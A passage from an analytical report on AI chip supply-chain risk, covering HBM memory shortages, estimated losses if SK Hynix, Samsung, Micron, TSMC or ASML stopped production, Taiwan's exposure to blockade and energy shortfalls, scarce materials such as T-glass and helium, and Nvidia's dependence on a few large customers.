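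Forecasts for the end of the shortage differ by two years or more. SK Hynix expects it to last until 2030. Micron expects memory to be much scarcer in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years than in 2026 and cannot foresee when supply will catch up. Chen expects supply to match demand no earlier than the second half of 2028. *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* (Hwang, 2026) also gives 2028 as the likely turning point. In July, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that investors were already worrying about oversupply.

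The longest forecasts come from the memory makers, which benefit when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts. Investors haven't fully accepted these forecasts. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak, even though the company had just reported record profits. But the makers have better information about orders than anyone else, and outside forecasters have badly underestimated prices. In January, analysts expected Samsung's ordinary DRAM to average $0.79 a gigabit in 2026. By the third quarter, the average for all makers was $1.90.

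Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* projects that DRAM capacity will grow by 50 percent between 2026 and 2028, or about 22 percent a year, with the expansion coming more than six months earlier than previously forecast. Demand already exceeds supply, so if it grows faster than that, the shortage will continue even after the new factories open. Micron forecast in December 2025 that the HBM market alone would grow by about 40 percent a year to 2028. However, Counterpoint warns that server buyers may be ordering the same memory twice, in which case some of the present demand doesn't exist.

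### Would one maker's outage cut AI chip production?

The argument that it would has four premises:

1. An accelerator of a given design takes a fixed number of HBM stacks.
2. The other makers have no spare capacity.
3. Nobody can build new capacity before the outage ends.
4. Chip designers take months to approve memory from a new source.

If all four hold, accelerator production falls by roughly the missing maker's share once stocks run out. Each is open to an objection.

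Some chips don't use HBM. Cerebras, one of OpenAI's suppliers, makes a processor the size of a whole wafer and keeps the model in 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself. This memory is faster to read than HBM, but there is little of it. A model with a trillion parameters of one byte each would fill 23 such wafers, while four of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, with 288 gigabytes of HBM each, could hold it. On-chip memory can therefore replace HBM for some inference, but this takes many more processor wafers, which also come from TSMC.

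Nvidia has also designed a chip for reading long prompts that uses GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards. Operators can also move intermediate results out of HBM into ordinary DRAM, which Podcast Pipeline describes as standard practice. Both methods reduce the need for HBM, but they replace it with other memory from the same three companies. If one of those companies closed, supplies of GDDR7 and ordinary DRAM would shrink too. The methods help more when a fault affects only HBM, such as a problem in stacking.

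The objection about spare capacity is stronger, because the other makers could convert ordinary DRAM lines. HBM brought in about a tenth of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, if Bernstein's estimates are right and Micron kept its second-quarter share. If an HBM bit sells for one to two times the price of an ordinary bit and takes three times the wafer area, HBM uses roughly 15 to 25 percent of all DRAM wafers. To replace a maker with a third of the HBM market, its rivals would need to convert another 5 to 8 percent of all DRAM wafers, and they have enough to do so.

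They lack equipment for etching the holes, thinning and stacking the dies, and testing the result. Howard, a memory analyst at TechInsights, says that tool deliveries, line conversions and new factories all take years. Conversion would also take ordinary DRAM away from AI data centres. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems have 1.5 terabytes of this memory for each ordinary processor, nearly three times as much as the previous generation. A cloud company that got its HBM this way might have to wait for the rest of the server's memory. Some conversion would still be worthwhile, particularly in a long outage, because more DRAM could be diverted from phones and laptops.

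New memory factories are slow to build, and Micron has cited permits and a shortage of skilled workers as further causes of delay (moomoo's *Micron Q3 FY2026 Earnings Conference Call*). But many factories are already under way, and together they may produce too much memory. Howell lists future overcapacity among the risks of the current boom. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, argues that the real danger may come when the new factories start up.

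A glut would hurt the makers' profits but protect their customers. At the start of 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*. If stocks of HBM reached that level, half of the world's HBM production could stop for a year without a shortage. Stocks are unlikely to grow that large, because makers usually produce HBM to order. Designers also need a particular generation, so old stacks may not fit new accelerators. TechInsights says memory is still cyclical, but less so than before, because most HBM isn't a commodity (*The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market*).

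The wait for Nvidia's approval matters less now that several makers supply HBM4, because Nvidia could order more from a company whose product it has already tested. The wait returns with each new generation of HBM, when one maker may be ready well before the others. It would be longest for a company that has never supplied Nvidia.

CXMT of China is the most important newcomer. Its share of DRAM revenue nearly doubled in a year to 9 percent, and its gross margin reached almost 90 percent, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). But it is far behind in HBM. Podcast Pipeline puts CXMT's mass production of HBM2, a type that first appeared in 2016, in the first half of 2025. A typical HBM2 stack is about a tenth as fast as Samsung's HBM4. Counterpoint expects CXMT's share of the DRAM market to shrink as its rivals sell more HBM4.

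CXMT may help indirectly, since every phone or laptop that uses Chinese DRAM leaves more of the other makers' wafers for HBM. American companies are considering buying Chinese DRAM, but Williams (2026) points out in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that they must weigh short-term needs against longer-term considerations. The United States restricts exports of HBM to China, which gives Chinese AI companies a reason to buy whatever HBM CXMT can make.

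### The loss from each maker's failure

The shortfall formula, loss = max(0, (s − u)D − B), gives a rough estimate of the damage. The table assumes that the market has four weeks of stock, which may be too high in the present shortage. It also assumes that a maker loses all of its HBM production for 26 weeks, except in the last column. Losses are in weeks of total HBM use.

| Maker that fails | Share, Q2 2026 | Loss, no spare capacity | Forecast share, 2027 | Loss, no spare capacity | Loss, 10% spare capacity | Loss over 52 weeks, no spare capacity |
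|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 50% | 9.0 | 39% | 6.1 | 3.5 | 16.3 |
| Samsung | 33% | 4.6 | 41% | 6.7 | 4.1 | 17.3 |
| Micron | 18% | 0.7 | 20% | 1.2 | 0 | 6.4 |

SK Hynix and Samsung are both single points of failure by this measure. Based on the 2027 shares, losing either company for half a year would remove about a quarter of that period's HBM. Losing Micron would remove about 5 percent over half a year, which buyers could probably manage, but 12 percent over a full year. The 2026 figures are shares of revenue and the 2027 figures are shares of bits, so small differences between them mean little.

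Rivals would need spare capacity equal to about a quarter of the whole market to cover a 26-week loss of Samsung in 2027, so moderate overcapacity would not be enough. Without any spare capacity, buyers would need nearly 11 weeks of stock instead of four.

The formula treats all HBM as interchangeable, which understates these losses for a designer whose newest accelerator can use only one maker's stacks. Assuming that a whole company stops production may overstate them, because SK Hynix and Samsung each have several DRAM factories, and a fire in one would leave the others running. Samsung is more exposed at the later assembly step. According to 권, it assembles its HBM in South Chungcheong province, so a disaster there could stop its output of finished stacks even if every DRAM factory kept working.

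A larger risk is that both Korean companies stop at once. Together they had 83 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and nearly all their HBM comes from South Korea. A war or a long national power failure could stop both. On the same assumptions, this would remove 17.6 weeks of supply in half a year. Micron makes its DRAM in Taiwan, Japan and the United States, so it would probably escape some of these events, but it could replace little of the lost supply.

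### Past disruptions

No maker has lost all its HBM production for months at a time during the AI boom. The closest recent event was a delay at SK Hynix. In October 2025 the company expected to start shipping HBM4 before the end of the year. TrendForce reported in June 2026 that SK Hynix had had problems with the timing of data signals, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. In the meantime, SK Hynix moved part of its capacity to ordinary DRAM for servers and low-power devices.

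AI chip production kept growing. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October was far higher than a year earlier. Samsung greatly increased its HBM4 shipments, and SK Hynix could keep selling HBM3E for older accelerators. Nvidia had also changed its production schedule for Rubin, so it may have needed less HBM4 in those months than its suppliers had expected. The episode suggests that a second approved maker is valuable, although the loss was partial and Samsung was already expanding. It also shows how quickly a maker can move capacity away from HBM, which is much easier than moving it back.

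In September 2013, a fire stopped production at SK Hynix's factory in Wuxi, China, which made about half of the company's DRAM, or roughly a seventh of the world's. SK Hynix restarted part of the plant within days but took months to restore full output. Market prices for DRAM rose by about a fifth almost at once. Computer makers paid more and kept producing, partly because ordinary DRAM from another company can usually replace the missing chips.

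Strikes are less dangerous unless they last a long time. Samsung's largest union struck for about four weeks in July 2024, and the company reported no disruption to production. Only a minority of employees took part, and highly automated factories can run for some time with few workers. Samsung has 33 percent of the market, so even a complete stop there would take 12 weeks to use up four weeks of stock. A complete stop at SK Hynix, which has half the market, would take eight weeks.

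### How far the makers depend on Nvidia

Nvidia is the largest buyer of HBM, and CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* describes SK Hynix as Nvidia's primary supplier. In the first half of 2025, a single customer, which analysts took to be Nvidia, provided roughly a quarter of SK Hynix's revenue. Nvidia's decisions also affect its suppliers' schedules, and its change to the timing of Rubin altered how much HBM4 each of them could ship.

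The boom in ordinary DRAM has since reduced this dependence. Bernstein estimates that HBM provided about 14 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and 12 percent of Samsung's. Nvidia buys only part of that HBM, though it also buys ordinary low-power DRAM for its systems. If Nvidia stopped buying, SK Hynix could offer the unsold stacks to other accelerator designers, and it could use the wafers meant for future stacks to make about three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM. At October's prices, switching to ordinary DRAM might even increase its revenue. During the shortage, losing Nvidia alone would therefore hurt the memory makers much less than losing SK Hynix would hurt Nvidia.

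This protection depends on demand from other buyers. Cloud companies now also buy much of the ordinary DRAM, for the same AI data centres. If they all cut their spending at once, SK Hynix would lose HBM orders just as the price of ordinary DRAM fell. Long-term contracts would reduce the losses, but the deposits and other guarantees behind Micron's contracts cover only about a fifth of the value of its backlog. For the rest, Micron would have to rely on its customers' ability to pay.

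The Bank of Korea estimates that South Korea's exports could fall short of earlier forecasts by as much as $100 billion if large American technology companies reduce their investment, Ganglani reports. That would be nearly a tenth of the country's goods exports, which are on course to exceed $1 trillion in 2026.

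## Chip manufacturing, packaging and lithography

HBM has three makers, but nearly all the processors that use it come from TSMC. TSMC also packages most of these processors and prints their finest layers on machines that only ASML sells. Nobody could replace either company within a year. Losing TSMC would reduce the supply of chips much sooner than losing ASML, because the machines ASML has already sold keep working for many years.

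### Making the processors

After a lithography machine projects one layer's pattern onto a coated wafer, a chemical washes away the exposed parts of the coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material below, add atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or lay down metal and insulation. Another machine polishes the surface flat for the next layer. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, first for the transistors and then for the wiring above them. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres.

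Large chips are much harder to make than small ones. If defects fall at random on the wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of chips with area A that have no defects is e^(−AD). A phone processor covers about 1 square centimetre. The main chip of an accelerator covers about 8, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once.

| Defects per cm² | Perfect phone chips (1 cm²) | Perfect accelerator chips (8 cm²) |
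|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% |

A foundry with three times as many defects as TSMC could still make phone chips at a tolerable cost, but it would throw away most of its accelerators. Designers reduce the waste by including spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, so real yields are higher than a calculation based on defects alone would give.

Foundries find the causes of defects by processing many wafers, which favours the company that already has the most orders. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Customers can't switch foundries quickly either, because a layout drawn for one foundry's process doesn't work in another's factory.

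Wei has an obvious interest in making a switch sound difficult, and companies sometimes change foundries. Nvidia had Samsung make its 2020 generation of gaming GPUs and returned to TSMC for the next one. A designer moving to a process that already works might therefore need two or three years instead of five, which is still far longer than the stocks would last.

TSMC had about 70 percent of the foundry industry's revenue in 2025 and Samsung about 7 percent, according to TrendForce. Analysts commonly put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90 percent. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, and 69 percent of its wafer revenue came from 5-nanometre and more advanced processes, according to a transcript of its October call published by 华尔街见闻. (Process names now identify generations and don't measure any part of the chip.) High-performance computing,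 which includes accelerators, CPUs and network chips, accounted for 68 percent of total revenue, and smartphones for 21 percent.

TSMC has no spare capacity at the leading edge. It is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production, building new 3-nanometre factories and planning to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. Customers also keep raising their orders, so Wei couldn't say in October whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

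Some of this demand may not be real. Wei believes that each customer's forecast is honest, but that the forecasts can't all come true because the customers can't all win the market share they expect. TSMC discounts the forecasts and sends its own staff to check the progress of American data centres and whether they have power. If it has still overestimated demand, the new factories would give the industry some of the spare capacity it now lacks.

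### Rival designs from the same factories

The leading accelerators compete for customers, but most depend on the same factories, run by TSMC. Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 both use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and AMD's MI455X combines chips made on its 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes. TSMC also makes the accelerators that Broadcom helps Google and OpenAI design, as well as Cerebras's wafer-sized processors.

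A few accelerators come from elsewhere. Samsung makes an inference chip based on technology Nvidia licensed from the start-up Groq, and Huawei uses factories in China. But these are a small part of what American AI labs use.

TSMC also makes most of the ordinary processors (CPUs) in AI servers. Wei said that CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators all use the same kind of leading-edge process, and that TSMC works with its customers to divide the wafers among them. A long stoppage at TSMC would therefore cut supply to Nvidia and its competitors at the same time, and a cloud company that found accelerators elsewhere might have no CPUs to use with them. Even a local disaster could affect several chip designs, because TSMC makes most of its 3-nanometre wafers on one campus in Tainan, in southern Taiwan.

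If all of TSMC's factories in Taiwan stopped, AI users would notice nothing in the first week. Data centres would run as before, and server makers would continue to assemble the accelerators they had already received. Some wafers in the factories would spoil, because certain steps have to follow each other within hours.

During the first month, packaging plants that were still working could finish the processors they had on hand. Nvidia's inventories equaled nearly four months of sales valued at cost in July, but they would probably not sustain deliveries for that long because they include memory and unfinished chips. TSMC had 82 days of inventory at the end of September, much of it half-made wafers that are unusable while the factories are closed.

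After that, hardly any new leading accelerators would appear for the rest of the year. AI companies could add very few computers, so training a larger model would mean taking capacity away from users. Phone and laptop makers would also run out of processors.

If Taiwan makes 90 percent of the leading processors, other factories have no spare capacity and the market has four weeks of stock, the shortfall formula puts the loss from a 26-week closure of Taiwan's factories at 0.9 × 26 − 4 = 19.4 weeks of supply. That is nearly three times the loss from an equally long outage at Samsung's memory business. If the closure also ruined the wafers in progress, TSMC would need another 13 weeks to finish new ones, and the loss would rise to 31 weeks.

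### Packaging with CoWoS

CoWoS starts with an interposer, a thin wiring layer that sits under the chips. Machines attach the processor chips to it with many thousands of tiny solder bumps and put the HBM stacks next to them. Resin fills the gaps and holds everything in place. TSMC then cuts the wafer of interposers into separate units, mounts each unit on a larger board, adds a lid that carries heat away, and tests the result. In the version for Nvidia's largest GPUs, the interposer uses small silicon bridges set in resin instead of a single large piece of silicon.

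The main difficulty in packaging is heat, because silicon, resin and the board expand by different amounts as they warm up. A large package therefore bends and can break its connections. Because a mistake at this stage wastes the processor and all its memory, designers are reluctant to give the work to a less experienced contractor, even at a lower price.

Packages are also getting bigger. The industry measures them in reticles. One reticle is 858 square millimetres, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC now makes five-reticle packages in volume and is developing nine- and 14-reticle versions. Wei believes that no other company can yet produce the five-reticle size. By area alone, a wafer has room for at most 16 five-reticle packages or five 14-reticle packages. In practice it fits fewer, because rectangular packages leave unused space at the wafer's round edge.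 TSMC could therefore produce fewer packages even as it processed more wafers. It is working on a method called CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers.

Analysts estimated TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expected well over 100,000 by the end of 2026. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would take about 60 percent of the world's CoWoS wafers in 2026, Broadcom 15 percent and AMD 11 percent. It expected TSMC to package about 86 percent of Nvidia's share and ASE and Amkor to package the rest.

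Advanced packaging made up only a little over 10 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the company's January call. Yet by July, packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", Wei said. Test equipment had also become scarce because some newer products take longer to test.

A stoppage confined to packaging would do less lasting damage than one at the chip factories. Server makers would still have packaged accelerators in the first week, but these would be running low by the end of the first month, while finished processors and HBM stacks piled up undamaged. ASE and Amkor could keep packaging the designs they already handle and install new lines over the year.

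The loss would still be large. If TSMC does 85 percent of the work and there are four weeks of stock, a 26-week stoppage would remove 18.1 weeks of supply, or 12.9 if rivals add 20 percent of the market's capacity from the start. Because packaging is already a bottleneck, TSMC would have no spare capacity to clear the backlog when it reopened.

### ASML and its machines

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, about 50,000 times a second. The laser turns each droplet into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The light reflects off a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and further mirrors shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer.

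Even the best mirrors lose about 30 percent of the light at each reflection. After eleven reflections, about 2 percent (0.7¹¹) is left. The source therefore has to be extremely powerful, and the mirrors have to be almost atomically smooth.

Nikon and Canon once led the lithography business but gave up on EUV, while ASML worked on it for about two decades before it had a machine fit for mass production. ASML now has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. A competitor would have to reproduce much of this network, especially the optics. The blog longform.social quotes a warning in the annual report that ASML would be "materially unable to conduct its business" if Carl Zeiss SMT, its only source of optics, could not maintain or expand production. A disaster at Zeiss would therefore be nearly as serious as one at ASML.

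China is the most determined newcomer to EUV lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Chipmakers can also do without EUV by printing a fine layer in several passes with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, as SMIC does in China. This takes more steps and gives lower yields. ASML also makes most of the suitable DUV machines, although Nikon sells some.

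ASML did not foresee the present demand. In July 2025 it told investors that it could not confirm growth for 2026, and its shares fell 11 percent (SiliconANGLE, *Chip gear provider ASML shares drop 11% on cautious 2026 growth outlook*, 2025). It now expects 2026 sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, over a third more than in 2025. ASML (2026) put its capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to increase it by 30 percent, to about 85, in 2027. It was studying a further 30 percent increase for 2028.

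By July, customers had booked nearly all EUV capacity through 2027, according to Euronext. In October, ASML said that its planned output would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking for ways to expand by more than 30 percent in 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). TSMC's chief financial officer had said in July that he saw no bottleneck for TSMC's own expansion, because it plans with its equipment suppliers well in advance. If he is right, the shortage will mainly affect companies that ordered later.

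If ASML stopped work, no chip factory would close in the first week. In the first month, customers would go without five or six new EUV machines, compared with the more than 300 that ASML has already delivered. The effect would grow slowly. Suppose 390 machines are in use at the start of 2027, ASML delivers none of the 85 planned for that year, and a machine normally takes six months to install and bring into production. The industry's EUV capacity would then be about 3 percent below plan in 2027 and about 16 percent below plan in 2028, even if deliveries resumed on schedule at the start of 2028.

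This estimate assumes that the existing machines keep running, but they need replacement mirrors, parts for the light source and visits from ASML's engineers. Servicing and upgrades brought ASML €3.29 billion in the third quarter, 28 percent of its sales. Large chipmakers keep spare parts and can do some repairs themselves, but if ASML's service business closed too, they would probably have to strip some machines for parts within the year, and output would begin to fall rather than just stop growing.

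A partial failure has happened once, in January 2022, when a fire at ASML's Berlin factory damaged an area where it made wafer clamps for EUV machines. ASML worked around the damage and reported no significant effect on the year's output. But a clamp is one component among thousands, and ASML's main assembly hall at Veldhoven or the Zeiss optics works would be far harder to replace than the clamp production area.

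SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also use EUV machines to make their newest DRAM. A long stoppage at ASML would therefore slow growth in the supply of both memory and processors, and a cloud company could not avoid this by switching memory or processor suppliers.

### Taiwan as a shared location

TSMC's chip and packaging plants are spread along Taiwan's west coast, with Hsinchu in the north about 200 kilometres from Tainan. Earthquakes are frequent but have so far cost the company little. TSMC recorded a loss of about NT$3 billion from a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off the east coast in April 2024. A weaker, magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck much nearer to Tainan in January 2025 and cost NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million), mostly in ruined wafers. That loss was 0.6 percent of the quarter's revenue.

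The most serious stoppage was in September 1999, when a magnitude 7.6 earthquake killed more than 2,400 people in central Taiwan and wrecked a major electrical substation. The chip factories in Hsinchu were largely undamaged, but they went days without normal power and took weeks to recover fully. Builders have since designed factories to withstand more shaking. An earthquake that destroyed the Tainan campus would severely disrupt the supply of accelerators, but one that shut down the plants in both Hsinchu and Tainan for months is much less likely because the two cities are far apart.

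All the plants share a power grid and its fuel supply. Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy, burns natural gas for nearly half of its electricity and closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. The gas arrives by ship as a liquid, and Taiwan stores only enough for about 11 days. TSMC's managers' first concern about power is electricity in Taiwan, according to Statementdog's summary.

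In March 2026, Iranian attacks halted production at Ras Laffan in Qatar. Taiwan had been buying about a third of its liquefied natural gas from Qatar and had to turn to other sellers. TSMC's revenue still rose 12 percent from the first quarter to the second, so any power problems did not visibly hold it back. Taiwan can replace one seller as long as ships can reach its ports.

*Lights Out?* (2025), a CSIS study by Mark Cancian and colleagues, used 26 war games to examine a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It found that without new deliveries, Taiwan would run out of natural gas in about ten days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so the government might be able to keep the chip factories running for some of that time by cutting power to other uses, such as air conditioning or other industries. The factories also need imported chemicals,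 gases and spare parts.

How much of this would happen depends on the kind of blockade. Finished chips leave Taiwan by air, so customs inspections at sea might raise the price of fuel and insurance without stopping exports. A blockade that also closed the airspace would stop deliveries at once, even if the factories kept running.

Estimates of the cost of a disruption in Taiwan vary widely. The consultancy BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association calculated what electronics companies would lose without Taiwan's foundries. The research firm Rhodium Group examined a blockade, and Bloomberg Economics modelled both a blockade and a war.

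| Estimate | Event | Cost in the first year | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG and the industry association, 2021 | Taiwan's foundries produce nothing for a year | $490 billion | Counts only the lost sales of electronics makers |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | More than $2 trillion | Taiwan's trade stops; leaves out sanctions and military responses |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | About $5 trillion, 5% of world output | Cuts Taiwan off from trade with the rest of the world |
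| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | About $10 trillion, 10% of world output | A Chinese invasion draws in the United States |

These amounts aren't directly comparable. The BCG figure is for sales, and Rhodium's covers economic activity at risk, much of it the revenue of companies that put Taiwanese chips in their products. Lost sales overstate the loss to the economy, because a car company that can't build cars also stops buying steel. Bloomberg's figures are for lost output. In the war scenario, a large part of the lost output comes from the collapse of trade with China and would occur even if every chip factory survived.

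All of the estimates also predate much of the AI boom. High-performance computing made up 37 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2021 and makes up 68 percent now. The same stoppage today would do relatively more harm to data centres and to the companies that have borrowed money expecting to fill them. None of the estimates includes a probability, so they can't give the expected cost of relying on Taiwan.

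### Glass cloth, insulating film and helium

Some much cheaper materials also have few makers. Glass-fibre cloth stiffens the board under an accelerator, and large packages need a type called T-glass, which hardly expands when hot. The Japanese company Nittobo makes nearly all of it. T-glass ran short in 2025, and in January 2026 the newspaper Nikkei reported that Apple was competing with AI chip companies for supplies. Nittobo is adding capacity, but most of it will not be ready until 2027.

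Other glassmakers in Taiwan and China are trying to enter the market. They have to produce fibres thinner than a human hair with almost no bubbles, since a bubble can ruin a board with costly chips on it. Qualification also takes months. T-glass meets most of the conditions for a single point of failure because it has no quick substitute, little spare capacity and, during the shortage, little stock. A serious fire at Nittobo's works in Fukushima could therefore delay accelerator production.

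The same boards contain Ajinomoto's insulating film. An analyst on TSMC's October call listed boards made with this film, along with HBM and packaging, among the possible limits on AI chip supply. The film has caused less documented trouble than the glass cloth. The board shortage of 2021 and 2022 resulted mainly from a lack of board factories. Ajinomoto has more than one plant in Japan, which offers some protection against a fire at one plant but less against a problem affecting the whole company.

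Helium has more producers but is harder to store. Chip factories use it to cool wafers during etching and to find leaks in vacuum equipment, and for many of these uses no other gas works as well. Companies extract helium from natural gas, so the halt at Ras Laffan in March 2026 also removed about a third of the world's supply. Liquid helium gradually boils away in its shipping containers, which can hold it for only about six weeks.

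Helium prices rose sharply, but TSMC's growth in the following quarter suggests that leading chipmakers got what they needed. They can recycle some of the gas, and because helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, they can outbid customers such as balloon sellers and some laboratories. A T-glass shortage is more dangerous because nearly all the buyers make electronics and need the material just as badly, which leaves few who could easily be outbid.

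The shortages have spread to simple chips. Wei said that power management chips, which control the voltage in servers, are in short supply. Foundries make them on decades-old processes that many companies can run, so the loss of one company would matter less, but an AI server needs these chips as much as its GPUs to run.

### Factories outside Taiwan

TSMC and its competitors are building factories outside Taiwan, which is the standard reply to worries about dependence on the island. TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona, including $100 billion announced in July 2026. The timing of most of this spending depends on the market, but some factories have scheduled dates.

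| Factory | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona plant | 4 nm | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC, second Arizona plant | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, third Arizona plant | 2 nm and finer | Before the end of the decade |
| TSMC, second plant in Kumamoto, Japan | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A | Since late 2025 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | Around 2027 |

TSMC gave the date for its third Arizona plant before it decided to speed up. It wants the site to become an independent cluster of factories, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. But TSMC is building even faster in Taiwan, where it plans 13 chip and packaging plants over the next several years, about 70 percent of its new plants, compared with five or six abroad. Two of the Taiwan plants will make 3-nanometre chips in Tainan, one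 starting in the first half of 2027 and the other in the first half of 2028.

If Taiwan's share of leading processors fell from 90 to 70 percent, a 26-week closure would eliminate 14.2 weeks of supply instead of 19.4. That would still be about twice the loss from a failure of either Korean memory maker.

Intel and Samsung offer protection against problems at TSMC as well as problems in Taiwan. Intel's 18A process is roughly competitive with TSMC's newest generations, and Newsquawk (2026) reported in July that 18A products had entered high-volume production with High-NA EUV machines. These are ASML's latest machines and print finer detail. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt them until 2030. So far Intel has used 18A mainly for its own CPUs, which are much smaller than the main chip of an accelerator, so success with them doesn't prove that its yields are good enough for large GPUs.

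Samsung's foundry has a large outside customer in Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 for chips from the factory in Taylor. Samsung has also earned a great deal of money from the memory boom that it can spend on its foundry. However, an AI lab that already depends on Samsung for HBM would rely on one company for two essential parts if Samsung also made its processors.

Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are planning their own chip factory in Texas, called Terafab. ASML has included Terafab's needs in its expansion plans. TSMC is discussing using some of Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC runs the factory. TSMC is also considering other sites in Texas. These projects could matter in the 2030s, but they will have little effect on an outage in the next two or three years.

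TSMC's existing plant in Arizona could be more useful in an emergency than its size suggests. Analysts put its capacity at 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, around 2 percent of TSMC's total for all processes. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest chips, and one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs uses two. If half the chips were usable, 25,000 wafers would be enough for 375,000 GPUs a month, or 4.5 million a year. To reach this number, TSMC would have to give the whole plant to Nvidia at the expense of Apple, AMD and others. The GPUs would also be a generation behind Nvidia's Rubin.

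In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC marked the first Blackwell wafer made at TSMC's Arizona plant, but the plant's chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. If Taiwan were cut off, the plant could therefore make millions of processors that nobody could package. Amkor is building a packaging plant nearby and expects to start production in early 2028, and TSMC also plans to package chips in Arizona.

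Intel may be able to help sooner. It already has packaging plants in the United States and Malaysia, and its EMIB-T method connects processors and HBM through small silicon bridges inside the board. Wei said in July that he welcomed this competition because every chip Intel packages leaves room for TSMC to sell another wafer. A customer that uses EMIB-T to package TSMC's processors still depends on TSMC, but if the wafers came from Arizona, only parts such as HBM base dies would, in principle, have to pass through Taiwan. Designers would have to prepare and test such a product before the emergency, because its package and board differ from those for CoWoS.

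## Revenue that depends on a few customers

A chipmaker that has secured its wafers, memory and packaging can still lose the customer it meant to supply. Cloud companies buy most of the accelerators, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for a large part of those companies' future business. Published accounts show this dependence poorly because they list the company that pays the invoice, which may be two or three steps removed from the lab whose demand led to the order.

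### What companies have to disclose

US accounting rules require a listed company to report any customer that provides 10 percent or more of its revenue. The company has to give the amount, but it can leave out the customer's name.

Nvidia calls a company it invoices a "direct customer". Some direct customers are cloud companies and AI labs, but others are distributors or server makers that buy for someone else. An indirect customer gets its chips through one of these distributors or server makers. If Microsoft orders servers from Foxconn, for example, Foxconn may be the direct customer and Microsoft the indirect one. OpenAI rents the finished computers from Microsoft, so it is one step further from Nvidia.

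In the quarter to July 2025, two direct customers made up 23 and 16 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that the largest two had made up 14 and 11 percent a year earlier. In the quarter to July 2026, only one customer made up more than 10 percent, at 16 percent. Nvidia appears to have become less dependent on its largest customer by share of revenue, but its total revenue had doubled, so 16 percent was about $15.4 billion, compared with $10.8 billion for the largest customer a year before.

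The half-year figures are less reassuring. Three direct customers made up 16, 15 and 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the six months to July 2026, or 44 percent together. Only one of them can have reached 10 percent between May and July, so the other two must have fallen below that from much higher shares between February and April. The totals imply that one made up about a fifth of revenue or more in the earlier quarter, and the other at least 15 percent.

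Between the same two quarters, Nvidia's sales to companies with headquarters in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while sales to American companies fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. The revenue that Nvidia attributes to hyperscalers also rose. The most likely explanation is that American cloud companies had Taiwanese server makers buy more of the chips for them. Nvidia's reported sales to a customer can therefore change by billions of dollars even if the same companies end up using the chips.

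Nvidia's revenue attributed to Taiwan tripled in a year, from $8.9 billion in the quarter to July 2025. Taiwan's own use of AI chips didn't triple. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, but the servers may go elsewhere, such as Texas.

Annual figures smooth out some of these swings. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the fiscal year ending January 2026 reports that one direct customer accounted for 22 percent of revenue, or about $47 billion.

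### The customers behind the customers

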